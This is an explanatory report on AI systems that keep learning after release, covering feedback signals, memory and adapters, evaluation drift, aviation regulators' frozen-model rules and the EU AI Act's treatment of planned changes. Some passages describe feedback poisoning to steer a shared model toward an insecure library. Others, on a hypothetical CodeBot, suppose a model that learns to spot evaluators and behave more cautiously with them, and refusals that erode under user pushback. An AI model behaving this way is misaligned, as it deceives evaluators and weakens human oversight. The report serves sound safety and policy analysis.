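# AI Systems That Keep Learning After Deployment: Feedback Loops, Security and Data Flows

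## How a system keeps learning after release

A continuously learning system is an AI system whose behaviour changes after release because of data from its own use. A frozen system, which regulators often call "locked", learns nothing from use until its developer releases a new version. Social media feeds have learned continuously for years, adjusting to what people click and watch. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants have mostly stayed frozen between releases, though there are now exceptions.

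A system that keeps learning after release usually does so through changes to its model's weights. An artificial neural network consists of many connected units, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the network produces useful outputs. A developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any time and then test it, put it into service or return to it later.

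A company normally releases a chatbot as one fixed checkpoint. Transformer's news article *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling such a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. The company may still collect the conversation and train its next version on it. Users of a frozen system can therefore influence training too, but only at intervals, and the developer has time before each release to inspect the data and test the result.

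### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company runs a coding assistant for a hundred thousand programmers. One in Leeds asks for a function that reads delivery dates from a spreadsheet. The assistant, running on checkpoint A, writes one that reads 03/04 as March 4, and the programmer accepts the code. Ten minutes later she notices that her spreadsheet puts the day first, swaps the day and month, and types a complaint.

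The company's software logs all this. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from such logs, represents each interaction as the user's task with its context, the model's response, and the user's next message. That next message may call for several changes that apply under different conditions, or it may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. For example, the Leeds complaint could mean using day-first dates for this file, for this programmer or for British users generally, and the log doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

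The company now needs a training signal, which is whatever it treats as evidence that an output was good or bad. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple scoring rule for code suggestions: 0.75 points if the user accepts, minus 0.25 if the user rejects, and zero if the assistant shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A model trained to maximize this score therefore learns to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Under this rule the date function scored 0.75, because the programmer accepted it. If the company had waited an hour to see whether the code was kept, it would have scored the same suggestion as a failure.

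Next, a training program updates the weights using a large batch of logged interactions, making high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is usually called preference tuning when the signal consists of approved and disapproved responses. One correction in a very large batch will usually change the weights very little, but if many British programmers have made the same correction, the new checkpoint, B, may read dates day-first by default.

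Before release, the company runs B through a fixed set of tests and compares the results with A's. The tests can catch only what they cover, and a set of coding problems may well include nothing about what 03/04 means. If B does no worse than A, it replaces A for everyone, including a programmer in Chicago who never complained. The log then fills with reactions to B's outputs, creating a feedback loop in which the system's outputs influence the data it later learns from.

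### What counts as feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a correction sent through a feedback form. It is easy to interpret, but it can give the developer more data than the user expects. A thumbs rating allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user gives feedback to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it.

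Implicit feedback is a judgement that the company infers from users' behaviour. For example, an edit that stays in the codebase suggests that the code was good, while a follow-up complaint suggests that it was not. Since April 2026, GitHub has collected both explicit feedback (thumbs ratings) and implicit feedback (the outputs that users accept or modify) for training from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats the amount of editing as a penalty, and uses it during deployment to choose among several trained versions of a model. Training doesn't strictly need a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the same model the user's follow-up message as extra context, and trains it by comparing its original answer with the one it would have given after seeing that message.

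Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real conversations message by message. They sorted feedback into praise and four kinds of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. (They count a correction typed mid-conversation as implicit, so the line between implicit and explicit feedback is blurry.) In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. When they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, label each message as positive, negative or no feedback, it was right about 55% of the time. Praise was also an unreliable signal of quality. The requests that drew it were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise a model for not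 refusing an improper request, so a system that learned only to earn praise would learn to comply with some improper requests.

Systems can also learn from later outcomes, such as whether the code passed its checks, the customer's problem went away or the borrower repaid. These come closer to what the operator cares about, but they arrive late. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps) can gain from them. Their agent handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and wrote itself lessons after every attempt. When it was told only whether each attempt was correct, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. It reached 2.6 times the no-memory rate when the agent also received the right sequence of actions after each failure. However, the benchmark's verdicts were always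 right, whereas a real customer may say a problem is fixed when it isn't. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

### Where the learning goes

People use "continual learning" for at least four arrangements, and their risks differ considerably. They differ mainly in whom one user's input affects and for how long.

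| Arrangement | What changes | Who is affected by one user's input | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic offline retraining | Shared weights, at the next release | Everyone on the new version, often months later | Until later training overrides it |
| Frequent updates to shared weights | Shared weights, every few hours or days | Everyone, almost at once | Until later training overrides it or the operator restores an old checkpoint |
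| Adapter updated during a session | A small set of extra weights | That session only, if the adapter is private | Until the operator discards the adapter, often at the session's end |
| Stored memories | Entries in a database; the weights stay the same | One account, or everyone connected to a shared store | Until someone deletes or replaces the entry |

Periodic retraining is the familiar way for a system to keep learning. OpenAI says ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated rounds of training for a chat model in production, in which the developers sample prompts from live traffic and select those the current model answers badly. The same cycle can run much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, a maker of coding software, can ship a new checkpoint as often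 as every five hours.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer can train while the main model stays unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn* compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, shows that one copy of the main model can serve several adapters at once, so a provider could in principle keep one for each customer. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that started each task with a new adapter, updated it every five steps on text from that task, and discarded it when the task ended. With this method, the system would use day-first dates in Leeds for the rest of the afternoon, and nothing would change in Chicago.

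To save time, a language model keeps a cache of intermediate results from the text it has already processed. If the adapter changes mid-session, the model produces the next word with the new version but still uses a cache from the old one. The answer then comes from a mixture of versions unless the cache is updated too. *LiveLoRA* (2026) offers a way to convert the cache without reprocessing the whole session.

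Users can review, correct and delete the memories ChatGPT has saved, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, but deleting a chat does not delete any separate memory made from it. OpenAI may also train its models on remembered information if the user's settings allow it. In the system that Tablan and colleagues tested, memories are shared across users and models, so a lesson from one session becomes available to every agent connected to the store. This sharing also makes such a store an attractive target for attackers.

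Definitions differ on whether a system with fixed weights and a growing memory is learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) counts only changes to the weights as learning, because an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) puts prompts, memories, adapters and weights into one framework, as different places to store an update. The wider definition is safer for judging behaviour, since a system with a growing memory can answer the same question differently next month. But harmful changes to the weights are harder to repair than harmful documents in memory. An operator can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but loses everything useful the system has learned since.

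### What a frozen system avoids between releases

If user reactions are used to update shared weights, anyone with an account has some influence over training. Most users will mean no harm, but someone who wants the assistant to recommend an insecure library can accept every suggestion that contains it and reject the rest. This is data poisoning, which means supplying data meant to make a system learn something its operator does not want. The same tactic has no effect on a frozen system until the next release, and by then the developer may have spotted the pattern.

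The other problem can arise without an attacker. Once checkpoint B reads dates day-first, some programmers in Chicago will accept the code without checking it, and each acceptance counts as new evidence for that reading. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give the exact condition for this kind of loop: the system's decision must affect which examples enter its later training data. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to, and a predictive policing system records crime only where officers patrol. Retraining creates no such loop if new examples enter the data regardless of what the system decides.

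Wang and colleagues saw a small version of this feedback loop within single tasks. Their agent trained partly on its own output. In failed attempts, the training text grew repetitive early and stayed that way, so each update reinforced the behaviour that had got the agent stuck. Averaged over three runs on a set of simulated household tasks, one model succeeded 50.7% of the time without this training, 53.1% with unfiltered training on its own text, and 55.7% when repeated phrases counted for less. Another model gained nothing from unfiltered training. The first model's full gain of 5 points is several times the reported standard errors (0.8 and 1.4 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its 2.4-point gain from unfiltered training is less certain because it is only slightly larger than the standard error of 1.9 points for that result.

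Freezing a model slows feedback loops of this kind but does not eliminate them. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, notes that loops are harder to detect when they are gradual, as they may well be when a developer updates a model infrequently. The paper also describes hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. If one system picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, a change in either affects what people click, and so what the other learns.

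### Why a test goes out of date

Evaluators of a frozen system test the same weights that users will get, but if the weights update continuously, users get later versions than the one tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a hypothetical example of how the system's behavior could change without any attack. Users push back when an assistant refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. A system that learns from user satisfaction then refuses less and less, until the original test of its refusals no longer describes it. This is plausible because later updates alter the same weights that make the model refuse harmful requests.

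Experiments have measured forgetting of ordinary skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* took one small model through tool use, financial questions and biology in turn. One method rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised the financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Another method trained the weights while keeping the model's behaviour close to the previous version's, and the model ended at or above its starting level on all three. How far a system departs from its tested version therefore depends heavily on how it is updated.

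Drift is the general term for such change. Both the system's behaviour and the incoming data can drift away from what evaluators assessed. A frozen system avoids only the first kind. For example, a frozen coding assistant trained in January has no information about a library released in March, so its test results also become outdated because the incoming data has changed, even though the system hasn't.

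### Where opinion divides

There are three main views on what to do. The first is that developers should release only frozen versions and assess each one before anyone uses it. The second is that a provider should describe a range of future changes in advance, have that range assessed once, and then make changes within it without another assessment. EU law already allows this to some extent. The third is that a system should learn continuously, provided that every update passes a check before it reaches users.

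The choice between continuous learning and freezing a model depends largely on how these systems behave. It matters how many accounts it takes to steer a shared model through ordinary feedback, whether filters can remove bad feedback without discarding the honest complaints that make learning worthwhile, and whether feedback loops go wrong often enough without an attacker to be a problem in practice. The path data takes through a product also affects what an assessor must examine, and a series of closely spaced versions might reveal something about the people whose data went into them. Most of all, continuous learning is justified only if operators can notice a harmful update within hours and undo it, and doubt that they can is much of the case for freezing.

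## The case for releasing only frozen versions, and what freezing costs

The basic argument for freezing is that a test result is evidence about the version evaluators tested, so people who rely on the result should be using the version that passed.

This matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software. Engineers who write flight software by hand can trace each part of the program to a requirement and explain how it meets that requirement. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that this doesn't work for machine learning, because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to what the aircraft needs to do. The agency suggests that extensive stress testing may partly compensate. But if confidence in a network comes mainly from testing one set of weights, it is hard to know how much of that confidence is still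 justified after the weights change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made the same argument about language models in January 2026. Before a developer releases a model, a government institute tests whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon and reports the results. The report is useful only as long as the public gets the model that the institute tested.

Fixed versions also make failures easier to investigate, because investigators can run the same weights again and try to reproduce the problem. If the model had kept learning, they would also have to work out whether the harm came from its original training, later learning, or both. Researchers, auditors and courts can use a version name such as GPT-4-0613 to identify exactly which model they are discussing, but a model that changes with every conversation has no natural boundaries between versions. An auditor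 of such a model would need continuing access to its weights and incoming data.

These benefits depend on the developer not changing the model after release. The Oxford article concedes that outsiders know little about how often companies update the models behind their products. A frozen-only rule would therefore need some way to confirm that the weights in service match the weights tested, such as comparing digital fingerprints of the two files.

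### Three ways a test result could expire

The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever programmers accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Several months of ordinary use could change CodeBot enough that those findings are no longer true.

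One route is capability drift. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons. It learns from those conversations and becomes better at exploiting software without anyone intending it, so the evaluators' finding of "limited help" no longer holds.

CodeBot might also become more willing to help, through the erosion of refusals described earlier. An attacker who pretends to be a security tester would then benefit from CodeBot's past interactions with real ones.

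CodeBot might also learn to recognise tests, because evaluators tend to write formally and probe systematically. It could then be more cautious with evaluators than with everyone else, in which case repeating the original tests would give a reassuring result but little evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

Later learning could plausibly erode a model's refusals, partly because it changes the same weights that refusals depend on. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and they can lose the ability to refuse harmful requests in the same way.

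All of this reasoning is about a hypothetical product. The Oxford article contains no measurements of how fast refusals erode or dangerous knowledge accumulates, and experiments on forgetting have had mixed results. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the July 2026 comparison of update methods, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. After each of three stages, the researchers also tested it on 50 facts that had not changed. With one method, which keeps the model close to its previous version, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first stage to 0.15 after the last.

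Many of the supposed changes on Wikipedia were only edits to formatting or wording. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the apparently serious collateral damage disappeared, as the score on unchanged facts stayed flat. In this cleaner test, a reinforcement learning method (one that rewards the model for correct answers) raised the score on the latest changed facts from 0.17 to about 0.22 without lowering the scores on other facts. This doesn't refute the Oxford argument, because remembering facts is different from refusing requests, but it does suggest that sharing weights can cause such losses but doesn't always.

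The risk that a model will learn to recognise tests is a weaker reason to freeze it, because the model may learn this before release, and freezing would then preserve the problem. The Oxford article also raises the concern that repeated testing could teach a continuously learning system to pass tests rather than to be safe. An operator can mostly avoid this by testing a saved checkpoint and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. That is harder when outside researchers test the live product without telling the operator.

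According to the January 2026 article, continual learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models. Cursor's coding model is already fairly close to CodeBot because it is updated frequently, but Cursor still releases it as separate, fixed checkpoints that somebody could test.

### What aviation regulators will approve

Aviation comes close to a frozen-only rule in practice. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in aircraft, air traffic management and other safety-related uses. The guidance covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes models that learn in operation. This exclusion leaves manufacturers of continuously learning systems without an established route to approval, although it does not ban those systems.

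EASA requires models to be frozen, but freezing alone is not enough for approval. Aviation engineers grade software by how much harm a failure could cause, with level A the most critical. For now, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only if they contain nothing at level A or B. Models trained without labels can contain nothing more critical than level D, which is near the bottom of the scale.

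In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. These also exclude online learning systems, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone regulation website 120magl. The specifications are not yet final. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* later reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

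In June 2026, EASA released a new draft of its guidance for comment. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and a developer can do all of it in a simulator and freeze the result before takeoff. EASA's announcement does not list learning during operation among the additions.

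The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes. A manufacturer of learned AI may record data from flights and use it to train a new version, but each version must go through safety assurance before use. The agency considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning AI, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It treats this as a subject for research and says such systems may need new regulations, such as requirements for active performance monitoring or recurrent certification.

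Both regulators seem to have judged that nobody yet has an accepted way to assess learning in service, but neither has shown that it is too dangerous to permit. The lack of an accepted method is a strong reason to freeze a system whose failure could bring down an aircraft. It is a weaker reason to freeze a writing assistant, because a bad update is usually a nuisance and the provider can reasonably find out whether continued learning works by trying it.

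### What a frozen model misses

The most obvious drawback of freezing is that users keep running into the same mistakes. Despite the concerns it raises, the Oxford article acknowledges that a frozen assistant cannot learn a team's coding conventions and will repeat an error even after a programmer has corrected it a hundred times.

A frozen model also becomes less accurate as the world changes, and how quickly depends on its job. A fraud detector can become outdated quickly because criminals change their methods to get past it. A model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate may lose accuracy when doctors adopt a new treatment or the hospital changes how it records test results. A model that recognises runway markings could stay accurate for years.

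Aviation regulators deal with the ageing of frozen systems by tying approval to specified conditions. EASA expects a developer to define the conditions in which a system will operate, and the FAA requires developers to consider the full range of conditions that the system will meet during its lifetime. If conditions move outside that range, the manufacturer must deal with the change through its safety programme for aircraft in service. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) also advises aviation authorities to ask how an applicant will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment. Even a frozen system therefore needs monitoring, and the Oxford article goes too far in claiming that an evaluation of a frozen model stays valid until the next update.

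An experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* shows how a version trained on the past can fail in the future. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B the annual reports of US companies and asked whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. They trained it one year at a time from 2015 to 2020, on about 500 reports per year, and after each year tested it on both earlier and later years. The scores on later years measure the performance users would have got if the developer had frozen the model at that point.

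Before any training, the model scored around 50%, no better than guessing. With three of the eight update methods, accuracy on later years declined as training went on. One of the three improved on past years while getting worse on later ones, so a developer who tested it only on past years could have released a version that was already out of date. The best method reached about 62% on later years, but by the end of the sequence only one later year was left to test, with 50 reports. The standard error was about 7 percentage points, so the improvement over guessing might be due to chance.

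Share prices are an extreme case because the useful patterns are faint and traders quickly exploit them. The experiment is better evidence of the danger of learning temporary patterns than of how quickly a typical model becomes outdated. It also complicates the case against freezing, because training on more recent data did not reliably produce a better model.

### How much can new information replace new weights?

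A provider can leave the weights frozen and change the model's input. The usual method is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the input. A coding assistant can then use a library released after its training, if the collection includes the library's documentation. Providers can also rewrite the model's standing instructions or give it a "playbook" of notes on what has worked before.

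*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested instructions and playbooks, though not retrieval, and the gains were sometimes large. In one experiment, an agent worked in a simulated version of Gmail on chains of tasks in which each step depended on the last, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to a particular email. The model Qwen-32B completed 32.4% of three-step chains on its own and 46.5% with a playbook drawn from earlier attempts. The playbook helped at every chain length without any change to the model's weights.

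Training the weights improved a smaller model even more. Qwen-8B failed every chain longer than one step before training. After training on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 20% of five-step chains. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models differed in size and learned from different material. But the model given the playbook could already complete about a third of the three-step chains, so its result is not evidence that notes can supply a skill that a model lacks entirely.

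In the original Wikipedia test, the best method for adding new facts was to write them into the model's instructions, which worked better than any of the weight updates. It scored 0.24 on changed facts by the last stage. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, or about three questions out of 50, but that loss may not mean much because this version of the test still contained the misleading edits. Instructions can hold only so many facts, and retrieval should work better for thousands of them because the model is given only the relevant passages.

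Rewritten instructions did badly when the useful knowledge was hard to put into words. In the share-price experiment, the same method produced generic advice on analysing companies, and accuracy on later years fell. A slight statistical tendency spread across thousands of company reports is much harder to write down than a fact like "this library replaced that one". Fraud detection probably depends on a good deal of knowledge that is similarly hard to write down.

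The same method also lost almost all its improvement on financial questions once it moved on to biology, as described earlier. That failure may be less serious than it looks. Each subject required answers in a different format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the lost points may reflect formatting errors rather than forgotten skill. A provider could also keep separate instructions for finance and biology and load whichever the user needs.

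The researchers conclude that changing prompts is not enough in most of the settings they tested. They ran most of the comparison on one small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they warn that the results may differ for larger models. Stronger models may well make better use of written information, which would reduce the disadvantage of freezing. On the present evidence, a provider can make up for much of that disadvantage when the new knowledge is facts or procedures, but less of it when the knowledge is subtle patterns.

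Updating the documents a frozen model uses is also risky, because a false or malicious document can change what the model does. A rule that froze the weights but ignored the document collection would leave much of the system's behaviour unassessed.

### Freezing does not clean the feedback

Many providers of frozen models still train the next version on what users did with the last one. Suppose attackers supply one in every thousand ratings of a coding assistant and use them to promote an insecure library. Collecting ratings for six months before training doesn't reduce the attackers' share, because honest and dishonest ratings accumulate in the same proportion. A reviewer who reads a thousand ratings chosen at random will see about one from the attackers, and it will probably look like a rating from a programmer who was happy with a suggestion.

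Experiments on feedback poisoning can test whether such a small share could steer a model. If it can, freezing does not stop the bad ratings from affecting the next release. Freezing also keeps that release in use until the developer replaces it.

The delay gives the developer time for inspection and also makes attacks harder to refine. An attacker could see the results of almost five attempts a day on a system that updates every five hours, but only two a year on a system released twice a year. The extra time helps inspection only if someone looks for the right problem. The assistant could pass a general set of coding tests and still recommend the insecure library whenever a programmer asks for a library of that type.

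Repairs take longer too. If users discover the bad recommendation a week after release, the developer may be able to block it with a filter, but correcting the weights means training and assessing another version. The stricter that assessment is, the longer users wait for the correction. The FAA recognises this tension in aviation, where data from aircraft in service can reveal a fault quickly but the time needed for safety assurance limits how often a manufacturer can update the model.

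## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

A provider can shorten that delay by having the assessment done before the problem appears. Before release, the provider writes down what later learning may change, which data it may use, which tests each new version must pass, and what happens to a version that fails. An assessor examines this plan together with the first version, and later versions that stay within the plan need no new assessment.

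The plan for a system that ranks job applicants might allow monthly retraining on recent applications for the same kinds of job. Each new version would have to rank a fixed set of past applications at least as accurately as the version it replaces, and its shortlisting rates for men and women could differ by no more than two percentage points. A version that passed both tests could go live the same day. Adding video interviews would need a new assessment, because the plan doesn't cover that kind of data.

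The argument for this approach is that applicants care whether a system ranks them accurately and fairly, not whether its weights date from January or February. If the tests measure accuracy and fairness well, a February version that passes them deserves about as much trust as the January one. Unlike approving each version separately, setting the tests early also commits the provider to pass marks before it knows how the next version will score, so it cannot pick the test that gives the best result for a version it already wants to sell.

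The plan has to specify the tests in detail. Suppose the test set contains 500 men and 500 women, and the system shortlists about 20% of each. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point limit on the difference would often reject a fair version by chance and sometimes pass an unfair one. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 3,200 applicants of each sex. An assessor who knows the limit but not the size of the test set can't tell how much protection the limit gives.

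### The EU's rule on planned changes

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) writes this approach into law for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in some regulated products. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

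A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. An unplanned bug fix that affects neither compliance nor purpose needs no new assessment.

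Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant as it changes, so stating that "the model will improve with use" is unlikely to be enough.

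Under Recital 128, the provider should have assessed the changes as well as described them. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it, but they do not themselves create obligations. The same recital treats a change as significant if it "may affect" compliance, whereas under Article 3(23) the change must actually affect it. This difference matters for a continuously learning system because almost any update may affect accuracy, and the provider can find out whether it did only by testing.

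The recital also describes continued learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Retraining that engineers start by hand once a year may therefore fall outside the special rule in Article 43(4). This probably makes little practical difference, because the general definition already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

A bigger weakness is that, for recruitment and most other listed uses, the company that writes the range of permitted changes also approves it. Article 43 requires the provider to carry out the assessment itself, so for now a recruitment company could approve a generous range for its own system, although the authorities can inspect its documentation later. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the provider has fully applied official standards or specifications. The European Commission can extend outside assessment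 to the other listed uses.

The Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so EASA's exclusion of systems that learn in operation does not conflict with Article 43(4).

### Feedback loops, poisoned data and monitoring

A system with an accepted plan still has to meet the Act's other requirements as it learns. Under Article 15(4), the provider must develop the system to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs, and must address any of these feedback loops that remain. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to these requirements, gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group. Fewer people from that group get jobs, and retraining the system on its own outputs can then make the bias worse.

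Feedback loops can also do damage without disadvantaging any group. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists them among the causes of drift in the incoming data. The rule on loops mentions only "possibly biased outputs", so other damage probably falls under Article 15's general requirement that a system stay accurate and robust throughout its life.

A provider can't easily tell whether retraining has hurt an ethnic minority without data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Organisations relying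 on this permission must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

Article 15(5) requires AI systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit the systems' vulnerabilities. It also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is manipulation of the training data. This wording does not clearly cover dishonest feedback, because someone who gives dishonest ratings from an ordinary account is authorised to give ratings and has not broken into anything. The explicit mention of data poisoning suggests that the article covers such a person, but a provider could argue otherwise.

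The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting those of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Under the AI Act's recitals, the provider should still consider poisoning in its risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses evidence about the system's performance throughout its life and uses it to check that the system still complies. According to Recital 155, this is "key" to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Monitoring can also reveal that the assumptions behind a pre-approved plan no longer hold. For example, if a recruitment system starts to receive many applications in a language that its fixed test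 set doesn't include, a new version could pass every test and still rank those applicants badly.

### When the rules begin, and what is still missing

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

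Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether learning counts as a change of design. Suppose a company releases a recruitment system in November 2027 and retrains it every week. By 2029 its weights could be completely different, while its architecture and training method stayed the same. On a narrow reading of "design", the system would still be exempt.

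Providers also have little official help in deciding which changes are substantial. According to CERRE, the European Commission had not yet published its guidelines on the subject in June 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave providers' obligations to later documents. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027, three months before the first group of providers has to comply.

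In the meantime, CERRE suggests borrowing from related laws. EU guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes, with a flowchart for telling them apart. The criteria in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act include whether an update opens new routes for attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. An update that lets a system learn from a new group of users could well do both.

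### Four changes to a recruitment system

CERRE tests the definition of a substantial modification on an imaginary retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's initial assessment did not anticipate it. It then describes four smaller changes and leaves open whether each would count, because the answer depends largely on what the vendor wrote in that assessment.

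In one case, a retailer's HR department periodically retrains a vendor's system on the latest twelve months of job applications, and performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. The change counts as pre-determined if the vendor's assessment described the retraining, the data, the tests and the acceptable size of any shift. A new version that exceeds the permitted shift falls outside the plan, even though the retraining was planned. If the assessment did not mention retraining and the shift affects compliance, the retailer has made a substantial modification and becomes legally responsible as the provider of a new high-risk system.

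A careful plan would also address the feedback loop in this data. Once the retailer has used the system for a year, the system will have ranked every application in the twelve-month window. If it is trained on which applicants got an interview or a job, its earlier rankings will have influenced all of that data. The vendor could require the retailer to have people review a random sample of applications without seeing the rankings, and to include those decisions in the training data.

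In another case, the HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change how much each criterion counts towards an applicant's score and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This involves no retraining or other learning, so the special rule for learning systems doesn't apply. The vendor clearly expected customers to change these settings, but it may not have assessed every combination. Giving work experience most of the score, for example, could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. The vendor could avoid the uncertainty by testing a range for each setting and stating that its assessment covers only that range.

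The vendor might also replace the general-purpose language model inside the system with a newer one. Of the changes considered here, this is the hardest to approve convincingly in advance, because it significantly affects accuracy and the vendor cannot assess a model that does not yet exist. At most, the vendor could commit in the plan to upgrading the model from time to time and set the tests that any replacement must pass. A gain in overall accuracy would not be enough to justify a replacement, since accuracy could still fall for one group.

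Finally, the retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies. The system would still recruit external candidates, but the vendor had it assessed for entry-level shop jobs. Using it to choose a finance director looks like a new purpose. CERRE is less sure and asks the Commission to clarify how far a purpose can expand within one listed use before the change becomes substantial.

Vendors can therefore choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one costs the vendor more at the start but means its customers need fewer changes assessed later. In a paper for CERRE, the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the definition, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. CERRE attributes the paper's views to him alone. Its project received support or input from companies including Apple,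 Booking.com and Microsoft, and companies that develop or use AI could benefit from such a reading.

### What an assessor would ask

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions, written with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions give a fairly concrete idea of what the retailer's vendor would need to document before allowing yearly retraining.

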